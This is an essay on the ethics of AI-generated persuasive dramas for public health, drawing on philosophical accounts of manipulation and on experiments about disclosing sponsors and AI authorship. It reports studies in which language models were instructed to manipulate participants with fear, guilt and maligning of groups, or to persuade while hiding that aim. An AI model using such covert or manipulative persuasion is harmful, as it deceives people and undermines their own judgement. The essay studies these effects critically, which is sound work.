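Audiences may not notice that a story carries another culture's values, because its details will look local. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Vijay and Diaz, 2026) gives the example of a boy who goes back to return extra change. In one version, Mark has been to baseball practice in Chicago and buys a sandwich; in the other, Biren has been to cricket in Bangalore and buys a samosa. The plot and the moral are identical. This is harmless in a lesson about honesty, but a drama about how a wife should treat her mother-in-law would export one culture's values to another. Catching this takes many people who know the place. *TALES* (2025), a study of how AI stories misrepresent Indian cultures, recruited 108 annotators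 from 71 cities, towns and villages.

A model's defaults come partly from the text it learned from and partly from its developers. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous (2026)* cites one study in which ChatGPT's stories matched and sometimes exceeded human stereotypes of men and women, and another in which most of 24 models scored left of centre on political tests. Models from Microsoft and OpenAI often avoided specifying the sex of the character in an ambiguous story. Gillespie, whose work *Neutrality Bites (2026)* discusses, thinks this was almost certainly a deliberate intervention. If so, someone at a software company made a decision about gender that a government ministry in Tanzania or India would consider its own to make.

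Developers also write values grids. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining (2026)* includes one that researchers wrote for training a model, and it counts propaganda and "undisclosed nudging toward conclusions" as violations. A model that followed this list strictly would refuse to write a covert health drama, even for a good cause. Many people would welcome that refusal, but bishops, ministers and viewers did not sign this grid either.

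Tailoring stories to each household removes the last safeguard, which is public argument over a shared story. Americans could argue about *Maude* because they had seen the same episode. Suppose an AI campaign made two versions, and showed the one in which the heroine ends the pregnancy to households predicted to approve and the one in which she keeps the baby to the rest. Each household would see a story it liked, nobody would complain, and the public would never have the argument. The publicity test would also have nothing to apply to, because there would be no single script for the sponsor to defend. The sponsor could publish every version and the rules for who sees which, but few people would read a hundred scripts. It would be simpler to show the same version to everyone in a district or language group. In experiments so far, tailoring arguments to individuals has made them only slightly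 more persuasive. If the same is true of stories, a campaign would lose very little by giving its audience a common story to argue about.

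## When a well-meant story becomes manipulation

Suppose nearly everyone in a country agrees that its dramas should encourage HPV vaccination for girls. A health ministry could still promote the vaccine with a story that lies, terrifies people or hides who paid for it. Many viewers would call that manipulation, including some who were glad they had their daughters vaccinated. Philosophers disagree about what "manipulation" means, and the disagreement affects which dramas a ministry may make.

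Most philosophers who write about manipulation place it between rational persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine, and coercion, which leaves them no reasonable alternative. In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a survey of the debate for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Noggle imagines that Irving wants Tonya to change her plans and has run out of arguments. He could charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his own plan, make her feel guilty, warn that her friends will despise her, nag her or play on something she fears. Most people would call most of these tactics manipulative, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

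### Five accounts, and a problem for each

One answer is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. A message flashed on a screen too quickly to notice would do this if it could make people buy a drink. But few methods work like that, and none of Irving's do. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes a sceptical politician who quotes Scripture to win over religious conservatives. He seems to manipulate these voters even though he needs them to reason, because they have to infer from the quotations that he shares their values.

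Philosophers can loosen this account to cover any influence that isn't strictly rational, but then it covers too much. A graphic film about smoking, an appeal to imagine yourself in someone else's place, a smart suit at a job interview, and practically all drama would count as manipulation.

Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery. The manipulator tries to give someone a belief, desire or emotion that falls short of the standard for it, such as a false belief or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. Iago gives Othello both. This account suits drama because it allows a frightening scene about a disease that people have good reason to fear. But it seems to miss a case in Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, in which a husband tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has cooked. She believes nothing false, and her alarm is reasonable.

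The husband better fits the view that manipulation is pressure, in which the manipulator attaches bad consequences to refusal without quite forcing anyone. This view does not easily explain Iago, who gets his way by planting suspicions, so most philosophers who write about pressure treat it as only one kind of manipulation. Noggle has since tried to unite the two kinds by arguing that both work by inducing mistakes, because a person who gives in to pressure acts against her own better judgement. But this may not be true of the wife, who could be using good judgement when she eats a bad lunch to keep her husband safe.

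Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions, in ways they don't notice and couldn't easily discover. This explains why people feel played when they find out. One objection is that manipulation can be open, as when a teenager nags for a new phone. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly use guilt or temptation have usually tried and failed to hide it, which may be true of some guilt trips but hardly of nagging.

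Political advertising raises the same difficulty. Lyndon Johnson's 1964 "Daisy" advertisement made an obvious appeal to fear. It showed a small child counting flowers, then a nuclear explosion, while a voice hinted that Johnson's opponent was likely to start a war. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, notes that people often cite the advertisement as a classic case of manipulation, although its appeal to fear is not deceptive.

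Klenk thinks these accounts should focus on what manipulators neglect, not what they intend. In his view, manipulators don't care whether their method reveals reasons, meaning whether it helps the other person see why they should do something and act on that basis. Roughly, someone passes his test if they would have chosen another method had this one not revealed any reasons. A politician who makes excellent arguments for protecting the environment, but would have said anything that won votes, fails. A marketer who advertises a medicine's real benefits on a poster can pass without caring what happens to the people who read it. An emotional method can also pass, because feelings can help people notice reasons.

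Klenk's account counts a lot of harmless behaviour as manipulation. Someone who dresses up for a first date chooses the clothes for their effect, not because they reveal a reason to fall in love. Klenk accepts that lovers often manipulate each other, that parents often manipulate their small children, and that this can be perfectly all right. His position is consistent, but it means that a critic who shows that a drama is manipulative in Klenk's sense still has to show that it is wrong.

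### Why a good purpose is not enough

Hardly any philosopher thinks a ministry can answer a charge of manipulation just by saying that the vaccine is good for people. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. Most people would excuse him, but they would also think it better if he had done it honestly. So there was a moral reason against the manipulation, even though it helped her do what she had decided to do.

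Paternalism means influencing people for their own good without leaving the choice to them. The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that manipulative paternalism is wrong because, even if I steer you towards a goal of your own, I don't treat you as free to decide whether and how to pursue it. Klenk (2025) similarly points out in *The Ethics of Generative AI* that AI systems can promote healthier behaviour or better learning by methods that bypass a person's reasoning or consent.

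Manipulation may not always take away people's control over their lives. Susser and colleagues think its deepest harm is to autonomy, the ability to decide for oneself how to live. Klenk and Hancock reply in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, and that researchers would have to test whether a given technology reduces autonomy. In an example from Gorin that supports their view, a doctor words the odds of a treatment so that a severely depressed patient makes the choice she would endorse on reflection, which her depression was preventing. The doctor takes advantage of a quirk in her reasoning, but she ends up acting more as she wants to.

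A good purpose can justify manipulation. Few people would object if an interrogator manipulated a terrorist into revealing where a bomb was. Susser and colleagues say that manipulation does a kind of harm, which a greater benefit may outweigh. A ministry that uses this argument has to show that the benefit is large and that no honest method would achieve it.

Vaccination dramas meet the first condition better than most. A drama that changes a mother's mind mainly protects her daughter, so paternalism towards the mother is only part of the issue. The second condition is much harder to meet. Even the advantage of stories over plain messages is uncertain. The ministry would also need evidence that a dishonest drama gets noticeably more girls vaccinated than an honest one, and nobody seems to have any.

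### Informing, persuading and "sneaky" persuasion

Some health communicators openly describe their work as manipulation. Witte, in *The Manipulative Nature of Health Communication Research*, writes that "our ultimate goal is to manipulate people into practicing healthy behaviors" and calls on the field to face this and develop ethical strategies. Most ethicists who write about public health have defended persuasion in milder terms. Ruth Faden argued in 1987 that a government campaign may persuade people as long as it doesn't undermine their understanding. Rossi and Yudell conclude in *The use of persuasion in public health communication* (2012) that persuasion is a problem in some circumstances but not in itself.

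Rebecca Brown (2025), in *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication*, thinks this approval comes too easily. Persuasion is usually defined as influence through reasons, which makes it sound respectful. But persuaders want a particular result, so they select the reasons that favour it. Brown's example is an imaginary leaflet that tells smokers about heart disease, asks them to picture their grieving families and lists the school meals the health service could buy with the money it spends treating them. These are real reasons to quit, but a reader may come away thinking that the savings would go to school meals, or feel pressure to quit that has little to do with the actual risk.

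She contrasts this with providing information, which means giving an accurate and balanced picture of the evidence. Nobody can include everything, but an informer selects what readers would find relevant given their own values, while a persuader selects what will move them. Informers can still recommend something, but they can't leave out the side effects to make the recommendation more effective.

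Persuasion is sneaky, in Brown's sense, when it looks like balanced information. One common technique is to report benefits and harms on different scales. A leaflet might correctly say that a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by 25 per cent and carries a 0.1 per cent risk of liver injury. If 2 in 100 readers would otherwise have a heart attack, the drug prevents 0.5 heart attacks and causes 0.1 liver injuries per 100 people. The benefit is five times as likely as the harm, but the leaflet's figures make it look 250 times as likely.

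Brown objects that one-sided persuasion exploits the trust that makes communication possible. If you ask someone whether they are going for a picnic and they reply that it's pouring with rain, you understand that they are not, because you assume the remark is relevant. Similarly, a patient whose doctor describes only the advantages of a treatment will assume that there are no disadvantages worth mentioning. Some people do expect health campaigns to be as one-sided as used-car salesmen, and Brown accepts that this makes the one-sidedness less wrong. But when expectations are unclear, she thinks communicators should act as though people trust them, because it is worse to mislead someone who expects honesty than to be honest with someone who expects a sales pitch.

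Her argument does not apply directly to most fiction, because she limits it to communication that looks informative. Nobody expects a soap opera to give a balanced summary of the evidence. She also treats openly persuasive campaigns, such as those that shame drink-drivers, as a different matter.

Some parts of a drama do look like information, though. When a nurse in a serial explains what a vaccine does, many viewers will assume that the writers checked the facts, especially if they know that a health ministry was involved. An epilogue looks even more like information. Brown's argument applies to both almost unchanged.

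A plot can also mislead without containing a false sentence. If every unvaccinated character gets cervical cancer, viewers may overestimate the risk. They make some allowance for the conventions of drama. For example, they know roughly how dangerous English villages are, so they don't believe the murder rate in detective series. But they may have no idea how common cervical cancer is.

Brown's reasoning suggests another objection to covert dramas, though she doesn't make it herself. A secretly commissioned serial looks like ordinary entertainment, just as a sneaky leaflet looks like information. In both cases, people relax for a reason the communicator knows is false. The breach is usually smaller with a serial, because fewer people rely on one for medical decisions. As with the car salesman, the objection doesn't apply if the audience knows who made the serial and why.

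### One vaccination drama in five versions

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can define manipulation. As a practical alternative, Anne Barnhill proposes identifying the feature of an influence that prompts the complaint, then asking whether that feature is objectionable. A good way to do this is to take one drama and change one thing at a time.

Suppose a health ministry commissions a serial about Amina, who has to decide whether her 12-year-old daughter should get the HPV vaccine. A neighbour has told her it causes infertility. Her sister is being treated for cervical cancer. After several weeks of doubt Amina talks to a nurse and agrees to the vaccination. The ministry considers five versions:

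1. **Accurate, with a named sponsor.** The opening credits say that the ministry paid for the serial and recommends the vaccine. The nurse says that the vaccine prevents most cervical cancers but not all, that a sore arm is common, and that women still need screening.
2. **Sponsor hidden.** Every scene is the same, but the ministry's name does not appear and the broadcaster promotes the serial as an ordinary family drama.
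3. **Risk exaggerated.** The credits name the ministry, but the nurse says that most unvaccinated girls will get cervical cancer. In fact only a small minority do.
4. **Each viewer's inferred fear exploited.** The facts are accurate and the credits name the ministry. But a platform uses people's searches and posts to guess what frightens them, and AI rewrites the story to match. A woman who lost her mother as a child sees Amina's sister die and leave two children.
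5. **Synthetic patients presented as real.** The story is the same as in the accurate version. Afterwards, three women introduced as patients at the district hospital describe their treatment. Their medical details are correct, but AI generated all three of them.

None of the philosophers has discussed this serial, so the verdicts below are inferences from their definitions. The first column uses the strict sense of bypassing reason.

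| Version | Bypasses reason | Trickery | Pressure | Hidden influence | Careless about reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, sponsor named | No | No | No | No | No, if the ministry insisted on accuracy |
| Sponsor hidden | No | Yes, if the ministry wants viewers to think nobody is persuading them | No | Yes, if it relies on viewers being off their guard | Probably |
| Risk exaggerated | No | Yes, if the ministry knows the claim is false | No | Yes | Yes |
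| Inferred fear exploited | Possibly | Only if the fear is excessive | Possibly | Yes, unless viewers know why they got this version | Yes, if results alone decide which fear to use |
| Synthetic patients presented as real | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The accurate version isn't manipulative on any of these accounts. It is one-sided because Amina was always going to say yes, but the audience knows who wanted her to. The exaggerated version and the fake patients are both manipulative on the last two accounts, and also on the trickery account if the ministry misleads people knowingly. There is little philosophical support for making either kind of drama.

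Under the strict forms of the bypassing and pressure accounts, almost nothing counts as manipulation, mostly because they were designed for other cases. A broadcast rarely stops anyone from reasoning, and the ministry cannot punish a viewer for ignoring it. But a serial can show the whole neighbourhood despising a mother who refuses the vaccine, and viewers who expect the same from their own neighbours may feel real pressure.

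Philosophers disagree about whether the exaggerated version counts as trickery. In Noggle's original account, manipulators try to induce a belief that they themselves regard as faulty. A scriptwriter who sincerely believed the inflated risk would have tricked nobody, although viewers would be just as misinformed. Others judge the belief by the objective facts rather than by the manipulator's opinion of them. On Klenk's account, what matters is whether the writer took any care to check the facts. That seems the most useful test for a ministry that uses a language model, since a model can insert a false figure that nobody intended.

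Hiding the sponsor is worse when more is at stake. Viewers lose a fact they could have used to judge the message, but this matters very little if they would hardly have cared, as with a line about designated drivers. Many parents would want to know if a health ministry had commissioned a story about vaccinating their daughters. Some would trust the story more, and others would trust it less.

The version that exploits personal fears is the most difficult. Cervical cancer does leave children without mothers, so the woman's fear may be fitting, and the serial tells her nothing false. A friend might bring up her mother's death for the same purpose, but the woman would know what the friend was doing and could say it was unkind. With the serial, she doesn't know that software has picked out her worst memory or that other viewers saw the sister recover. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper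 report that Facebook could detect when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. The company said it had never used this information to target advertisements.

A ministry shouldn't claim that the fake patients are real, even if their correct medical details make the deception seem less serious. The claim is meant to give viewers three witnesses the ministry doesn't have. If real patients want privacy, the ministry can use actors or synthetic faces to describe what many patients have been through, as long as it tells the audience. It should also make the label hard to miss, since about half of the viewers in the Delhi trial took the AI presenter for a real person.

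Klenk's account has an advantage when a ministry uses AI to test many versions of a story and keeps the most effective one. That version may be accurate, but the ministry was careless in Klenk's sense if it would have kept a misleading one that did better. If reviewers reject misleading versions before the test, the charge no longer holds, because the ministry would not have kept a misleading one.

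The account also helps when nobody intended to manipulate anyone. Philosophers disagree about whether software that selects frightening stories because they get results can manipulate people, since it has no intentions in the ordinary sense. One proposal is to ask whether its designers took enough care to prevent manipulative influence. Under this proposal, a ministry could be responsible for a manipulative serial even if nobody meant to manipulate the audience.

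### What Google DeepMind measured

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), published by Google DeepMind in March 2026, is the largest attempt so far to measure manipulation by a language model. It defines harmful manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. It counts the attempt itself as a harm, called process harm, even if it fails. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off.

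To measure the process, they counted how often the company's Gemini 3 Pro used any of eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perceptions, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The list draws on several of the philosophical accounts. False promises, for instance, are trickery, while appeals to guilt and demands to conform are forms of pressure.

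The nine experiments had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, and covered public policy, investment and health. In the health experiments, people chose between two invented food supplements, one more effective and the other with a lower risk of side effects. They rated their preference from 0 to 100, then either read cards that favoured one supplement or exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model. For one group, the researchers told the model to win people over to one supplement using the manipulative cues. For another, they gave it the same hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone or make things up. Afterwards, participants could give up part of their payment for a trial supply of the supplement they preferred. The researchers explained the deception at the end.

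The model used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3 per cent of its responses when the researchers told it to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when they did not. These figures cover only the conversations about public policy, where the researchers had checked the AI judge that counted the cues. Fear, guilt and maligning other groups were the most common cues.

More manipulation did not reliably mean more influence. On public policy, both versions of the model changed beliefs more than the cards did, but the one told to manipulate changed them no more than the other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in beliefs and behaviour, while maligning other groups and making people doubt their surroundings were associated with more change in beliefs. These are only correlations. The model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, for example, which would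 make fear look less effective than it is.

The model had the most influence on investment and the least on health. People who talked to the manipulative version about supplements were more likely than the others to switch their preference. But the version with no instruction to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference people already had. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have made it dull on medical subjects, and that the health cards, which looked like reviews from other users, were unusually persuasive. Results from India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a ministry should not assume that a test done abroad applies at home.

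The study has limits as a guide to drama. It covered only text conversations and did not test AI as a tool for making manipulative content, which is what a campaign would use it for. Its measure of influence also includes honest persuasion. Counting appeals to fear is a rough way to detect manipulation, because some fears are warranted, and Amina's sister really is in danger. Still, a sponsor who asks a model for a persuasive script should check it for appeals to guilt and scaremongering, even after telling the model not to deceive anyone. The results also don't support the idea that more frightening messages work better.

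### All stories carry values, and advertisers do worse

Defenders of entertainment-education reply that all stories influence people, whether or not anyone intends it. That is true, and it is why there is nothing wrong with the accurate version of Amina's story having a point of view.

The fact that some influence is unavoidable does not justify every form of it. In Noggle's example, a man on his way to a job interview can't avoid bumping into people in a crowded subway carriage, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. In Gorin's, a doctor has to describe a treatment either by how many patients survive or by how many die, and both descriptions are true. If he quotes the 10 per cent who die so that a 90-year-old patient will refuse a treatment he doesn't want to give her, he can't excuse himself by saying that he had to put it somehow. Scriptwriters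 likewise have to decide whether a character like Amina's sister lives, but they don't have to base that decision on which viewers have lost their mothers.

Dramatists may still deserve more freedom than doctors. Noggle suggests that playing on an audience's emotions in drama may not be wrong at all, and Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, point out that people applaud artists who manipulate an audience to create an effect. But people go to a tragedy expecting it to make them cry, and the feeling has usually passed by the time they get home, whereas the ministry wants its viewers to go to a clinic the next day. The comparison with art becomes weaker the more a story aims to change what people do afterwards.

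The other common defence is that commercial media already persuade people to drink, gamble and eat badly. This is a strong argument for letting public agencies make entertaining dramas with large budgets and famous actors, but a much weaker one for deceiving the audience. The viewers did not make the advertisements, and if an advertisement has already misled them, a ministry does not restore their judgement by misleading them in the opposite direction.

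The defence is stronger when a drama undoes a particular manipulation. Susser and colleagues distinguish influences that exploit people's weaknesses from those that correct them. A serial that shows how an advertiser makes drinkers look popular, or how a rumour about infertility spreads, could leave viewers better able to decide for themselves. Gorin's example of a depressed patient suggests that even a slightly manipulative story could do the same for someone whose judgement is already distorted. But this defence applies only to people who are mistaken by their own standards, so it does not justify a ministry manipulating parents who understand the vaccine and still refuse it.

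A health ministry also has more to lose than a brewer. Brown expects that people who discover this kind of persuasion would stop trusting the institution behind it, though she calls this rather speculative. If a newspaper revealed that the patients in a vaccine film had never existed, opponents of vaccination could cite the film for years as a real case of deception.

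## What disclosure does to an audience

The ministry behind Amina's story may worry that disclosing its role will reduce vaccinations, and the size of any reduction depends on what it discloses. Source disclosure identifies the content as AI-made, or the audience's conversation partner as an AI. Sponsor disclosure identifies who paid for the content. Intent disclosure reveals that someone is trying to persuade the audience, and of what. Nearly all the experiments on these disclosures used written messages, advertisements or chatbots, so their results apply to drama only by analogy.

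### Learning that AI wrote it

Telling readers that AI wrote an argument seems to make almost no difference to how much it persuades them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a short argument, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that the author was an expert AI model, others read that it was a human policy expert, and the rest read nothing about the author. On average, support for the policy rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed that rise by only 0.11 points compared with no label (confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label also had no clear effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

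This was not because everyone had already guessed that AI wrote the message. Among people who saw no label, 31 per cent thought AI had written it, 39 per cent thought a human had, and the rest were unsure. The label therefore told many readers something new, and nearly all of them believed it.

The same may not hold for a drama, for two reasons. The label called the AI an expert, which is more flattering than most labels would be. And the messages relied on evidence and logic, which readers can judge without knowing the author. Gallegos and colleagues expect labels to reduce persuasion more if AI writes in a more human way. They mention vivid imagery and personal stories as typical of human persuasion, and a serial consists mostly of these.

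Readers' reactions to AI-written stories about a school district support that suspicion. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* used AI to turn comments on a plan to redraw school zones into first-person stories, each combining several people's experiences. When 21 community members were told how the stories were made, most accepted the method, because there were thousands of comments to get through and people had checked the results. Five had reservations about using AI for this, and one parent said the team had "just created an avatar parent".

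The researchers also told American parents recruited online, who had no connection with the district, that AI had written the stories they had just read. Many didn't mind, and others found the stories less credible but still useful. Several were upset or even felt scammed, especially if they had read stories full of personal experience. Those stories had earned more respect and trust than stories built on opinions, so personal experience may make a story more effective but also make people angrier when they learn that nobody lived through it. The parents' written comments don't show whether learning about the AI changed anyone's mind about school zones.

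In the same experiment, 28 per cent of the parents who read lightly edited comments from real people thought AI had written them. A sponsor that hires human writers may therefore have to tell its audience that people wrote the material.

A warning on synthetic video may fail because viewers don't take it in. In the Delhi trial, about half of the women mistook an openly artificial presenter for a real person. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues studied visible and audible flaws instead of warnings in *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026). They showed 365 Americans a seven-minute educational video about viruses, either as recorded or with a deepfake face, a deepfake voice or both. Deepfake flaws made the video less credible, but people learned about as much from it as from the original.

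That experiment took place in 2023. Newer video models leave fewer flaws for viewers to notice, so audiences will depend more on labels. Neither trial compared the same synthetic video with and without a warning, so we don't know from them how a warning affects viewers' beliefs when they do take it in.

### Naming the sponsor

Most of what researchers know about naming a sponsor comes from product placement, sponsored posts and paid articles. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, pooled 61 papers covering nearly 279,000 people. Labels helped people recognise advertising and understand its purpose. They also made people more resistant, lowered their opinion of the brand and made the content less credible. Labels had no statistically significant effect on what people said they would do, such as buy the product.

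That last result offers a health ministry little reassurance because it concerns brands. A label on a sponsored post reveals that someone stands to make money, whereas a ministry's name might add credibility for viewers who trust the ministry and reduce it for those who don't. Large effects in opposite directions could therefore cancel out in the average.

*Informing Consumers about "Hidden" Advertising* (Boerman and van Reijmersdal, 2016) found across 21 studies that awareness of disclosure labels was rather low, although people who did notice one became more alert to persuasion. A small average effect may therefore mean only that the label was easy to miss. The paper recommends showing the label for at least three seconds and explaining any logo in words. Otherwise, a sponsor could use a logo that no one understands and comply with a labelling rule without losing any influence over the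 audience.

A label also matters more when it tells people something they don't know. *This Post Is Sponsored* (Boerman, Willemsen and van der Aa, 2017) tested the word "Sponsored" on Facebook posts from a celebrity and from a brand. The label made people think more about persuasion only when the celebrity had posted, presumably because people already know that a brand wants to sell them something. A soap opera resembles the celebrity's post, since its audience has little reason to suspect a sponsor.

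Experiments on whether a label should come before or after the content have contradicted one another, but Eisend and colleagues conclude that timing matters. According to the theory they draw on, a label shown beforehand should make people pay closer attention to the sponsored part and remember it better. A label shown afterwards may prompt them to correct for an influence they have just noticed, and to think worse of the message.

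If so, the closing credit that Jef Loeb proposed for the American anti-drug dramas might have weakened their influence on viewers more than he expected, at least among those who stayed to read it. It would also have come too late to help anyone decide whether to watch.

### Revealing the aim

In the experiments so far, disclosing the intent to persuade has had a much larger effect than an AI label. The clearest evidence comes from *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026). In late July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. The researchers chose policies on which chatbots had been persuasive in the large study by Hackenburg and colleagues. They also reused that study's most effective instructions, which told the model to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing that it was trying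 to. Participants exchanged two to six rounds of messages with the chatbot and rated their support for the policy before and after.

One group saw no disclosure. A second group saw a card with the European Union's badge for AI-generated content, which told them they were about to talk to a chatbot, and a banner repeated this during the conversation. The third group saw a card with the same badge, which also warned that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion", named the position it would argue for, quoted its instructions, and said it had been told not to mention any of this. The chatbot ran the same way for everyone because its server never received the participant's group.

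| | No disclosure | AI label | AI label, aim and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in support for the policy (0–100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Aware of an attempt to persuade them (1–7) | 4.63 | 4.49 | 5.20 |
| Looked for flaws and argued back (1–7) | 3.45 | 3.60 | 4.09 |
| Thought the chatbot tried to manipulate them (1–7) | 2.57 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
| Felt angry or irritated (1–7) | 1.72 | 1.74 | 1.87 |
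| Warmth towards the chatbot (0–100) | 63.1 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| Found the campaign's approach acceptable (1–7) | 4.85 | 4.80 | 4.46 |
| Favoured penalties for the campaign (1–7) | 3.49 | 3.45 | 3.81 |

The rises in support are raw averages. The other figures are estimates for someone who began in the middle of the support scale.

The AI label had no measurable effect, and the trial was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people who saw the label, 98 per cent remembered it, so they hadn't overlooked it. The label was redundant because 98 per cent of the group without it also knew they had been talking to an AI. Almost a third of that group remembered a label they had never seen.

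Revealing the chatbot's aim and instructions cut the rise in support by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone (interval 4.4 to 9.3). Participants became more sceptical but hardly any angrier. They also stayed in the conversation slightly longer than people who saw no disclosure. Of those told the aim and instructions, 15.5 per cent openly disagreed with the chatbot, about twice the share in either other group. This differs from the reactance that makers of educational dramas worry about.

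People who knew the aim also judged the campaign more harshly. They found its methods less acceptable and were more inclined to call it untrustworthy or say it should answer publicly for them. The AI label did not have this effect. But even after reading the instructions, the average participant still rated the campaign on the approving side of the scale.

For an honest sponsor, the most important limitation is that participants learned both that the chatbot was meant to change their minds and that it had been instructed to hide this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the two disclosures. A ministry that is open about its aim has no such instruction to disclose. If the secrecy put people off more than the aim did, a plain statement such as "The health ministry paid for this serial to encourage vaccination" would reduce the effect by much less than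 half.

Other limitations could make the loss larger or smaller in practice. About a fifth of the group did not correctly recall the intent disclosure, and the researchers estimate that, among those who took it in, it reduced the rise in support by 8.6 points. Everyone had to stay for two rounds, whereas in real life some would have left on reading the warning. On the other hand, people may get used to such notices and stop reacting. The trial tested one model with one persuasive style, on topics chosen because people could be persuaded about them. It also never named the organisation behind the campaign, so it can't show how people would respond to a sponsor they trust. Disclosure also relies on the organisation to tell the truth.

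### From a chatbot to a soap opera

The most direct evidence on entertainment-education comes from *The more you say, the less they hear* (2015), an experiment on hearing protection with 336 people. It compared three disclosure messages, some more explicit than others, with no disclosure. The more explicit messages made people less absorbed in the story, less inclined to identify with its characters and more inclined to argue with it. They also worsened attitudes to hearing protection and to the source by reducing absorption and increasing counterarguing, but the less explicit messages did not.

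This is what Slater and Rouner's theory predicts, since a viewer who has just read about a story's purpose will find that purpose harder to forget. The evidence for the last step is weaker than for the others, because the researchers randomly assigned the disclosures but not how absorbed viewers became. It is also unclear why milder wording did no harm. A tactful sentence may be able to inform people without spoiling the story, or the milder messages may have done no damage because they told people very little.

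A serial could lose more from disclosure than the chatbot did, because news of a hidden purpose would probably surprise the audience of a show like *The OC* more than it would surprise someone already discussing policy with a campaign's chatbot.

The loss may also be smaller for serials. The banner reminded chatbot users of the aim throughout a short conversation, while a viewer might read one line in the credits and then spend a year with the characters. Many serials have also been fairly open about their aims, especially in their epilogues. *Reinforcement or Reactance?* (2012) points out that an explicit appeal after a story could clarify its message or provoke the resistance that the story avoided, a risk Sabido evidently thought was worth taking for the sake of clarity.

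### What openness costs a campaign

A campaign's total effect is roughly the number of people it reaches multiplied by the average change in each. If disclosure leaves a fraction *s* of the effect, the campaign has to reach 1/*s* times as many people for the same total. With disclosure, the chatbot's effect fell from 12.6 points to 6.3, so *s* is 0.5 and the campaign would need twice as many conversations. Given the uncertainty in the trial, it could need anywhere from about one and a half to nearly four times as many.

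With disclosure, the campaign may actually need a little more than twice as many people. All the participants talked to the chatbot, so some of the rise in every group could come from answering the same questions twice. If that accounted for 2 points, disclosure would have cut the chatbot's effect from 10.6 points to 4.3, and the campaign would need about two and a half times as many people.

Suppose disclosure halves a drama's effect in the same way. In the earlier HIV testing example, a typical drama raised the share of young adults who got tested from 40 to 44 per cent, or 4,000 extra people among 100,000 viewers. If disclosure reduced the gain to 2 percentage points, the health office would need 200,000 viewers to get the same 4,000. AI can make another version of the serial cheaply, but a small district may not have another 100,000 young adults to watch it.

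The office could recover much of the effect lost to disclosure by choosing a better story. On the earlier assumptions, an average drama has an effect of 0.112 standard deviations, and the best of 100 versions adds about 0.09. If disclosure halved the total, the best version would still have an effect of about 0.10, nearly as large as that of an average version without disclosure. The office would need to test the versions well, preferably with the disclosure attached, because the version that works best on unsuspecting viewers may not work best on informed ones.

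Secrecy can also reduce a campaign's effect if viewers discover it. Suppose a ministry plans one serial a year for ten years. If it discloses its aim, each serial has half its full effect, so the ten together have the effect of five at full strength. If it hides its aim, each serial has its full effect until viewers find out, after which they ignore the rest. With a 17 per cent chance of discovery each year, the two plans have about the same total effect on average. At 30 per cent, the covert plan averages the effect of only about 3.2 full-strength serials.

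Nobody has measured how much influence a health ministry would lose if a covert campaign were exposed, and it is harsh to assume it would lose all of it. But exposure is a realistic risk. Salon exposed the American drug office's arrangement within two years of its start, and dozens of writers, contractors and network staff would know about any similar scheme. A covert campaign made by three people with a language model might stay secret for longer.

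### Better judgement or mere distrust

If half of a message's effect disappears once people know its aim, that half depended on their not knowing the aim or not thinking about it. That is worrying on the hidden-influence account of manipulation, but it doesn't show that the lost half was illegitimate. People who learn the aim may examine the message more carefully and reject its weak points, or they may discount everything it says, including what is true and useful to them.

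The chatbot trial contains signs that participants both examined the message more closely and discounted it regardless of its quality. Those who knew the aim said they looked harder for flaws, though they may not have found real ones. The estimated loss of persuasion appeared on all 60 issues, which might suggest general discounting, since the chatbot's case was presumably stronger on some issues than on others. However, the statistical method pulls the estimates for individual issues towards the average, which makes the effects look more uniform than they are.

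Audiences can also have good reason to discount a message as a whole. If a neutral expert says that three studies support a policy, a listener can infer that the evidence mostly favours it. If someone with orders to promote the policy cites the same three studies, the listener learns only that they exist, and there could be ten on the other side. She is right to change her mind less, even if every word is true. Accuracy was a further reason for caution in this case. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same kind of instructions, 62 per cent of its factual claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

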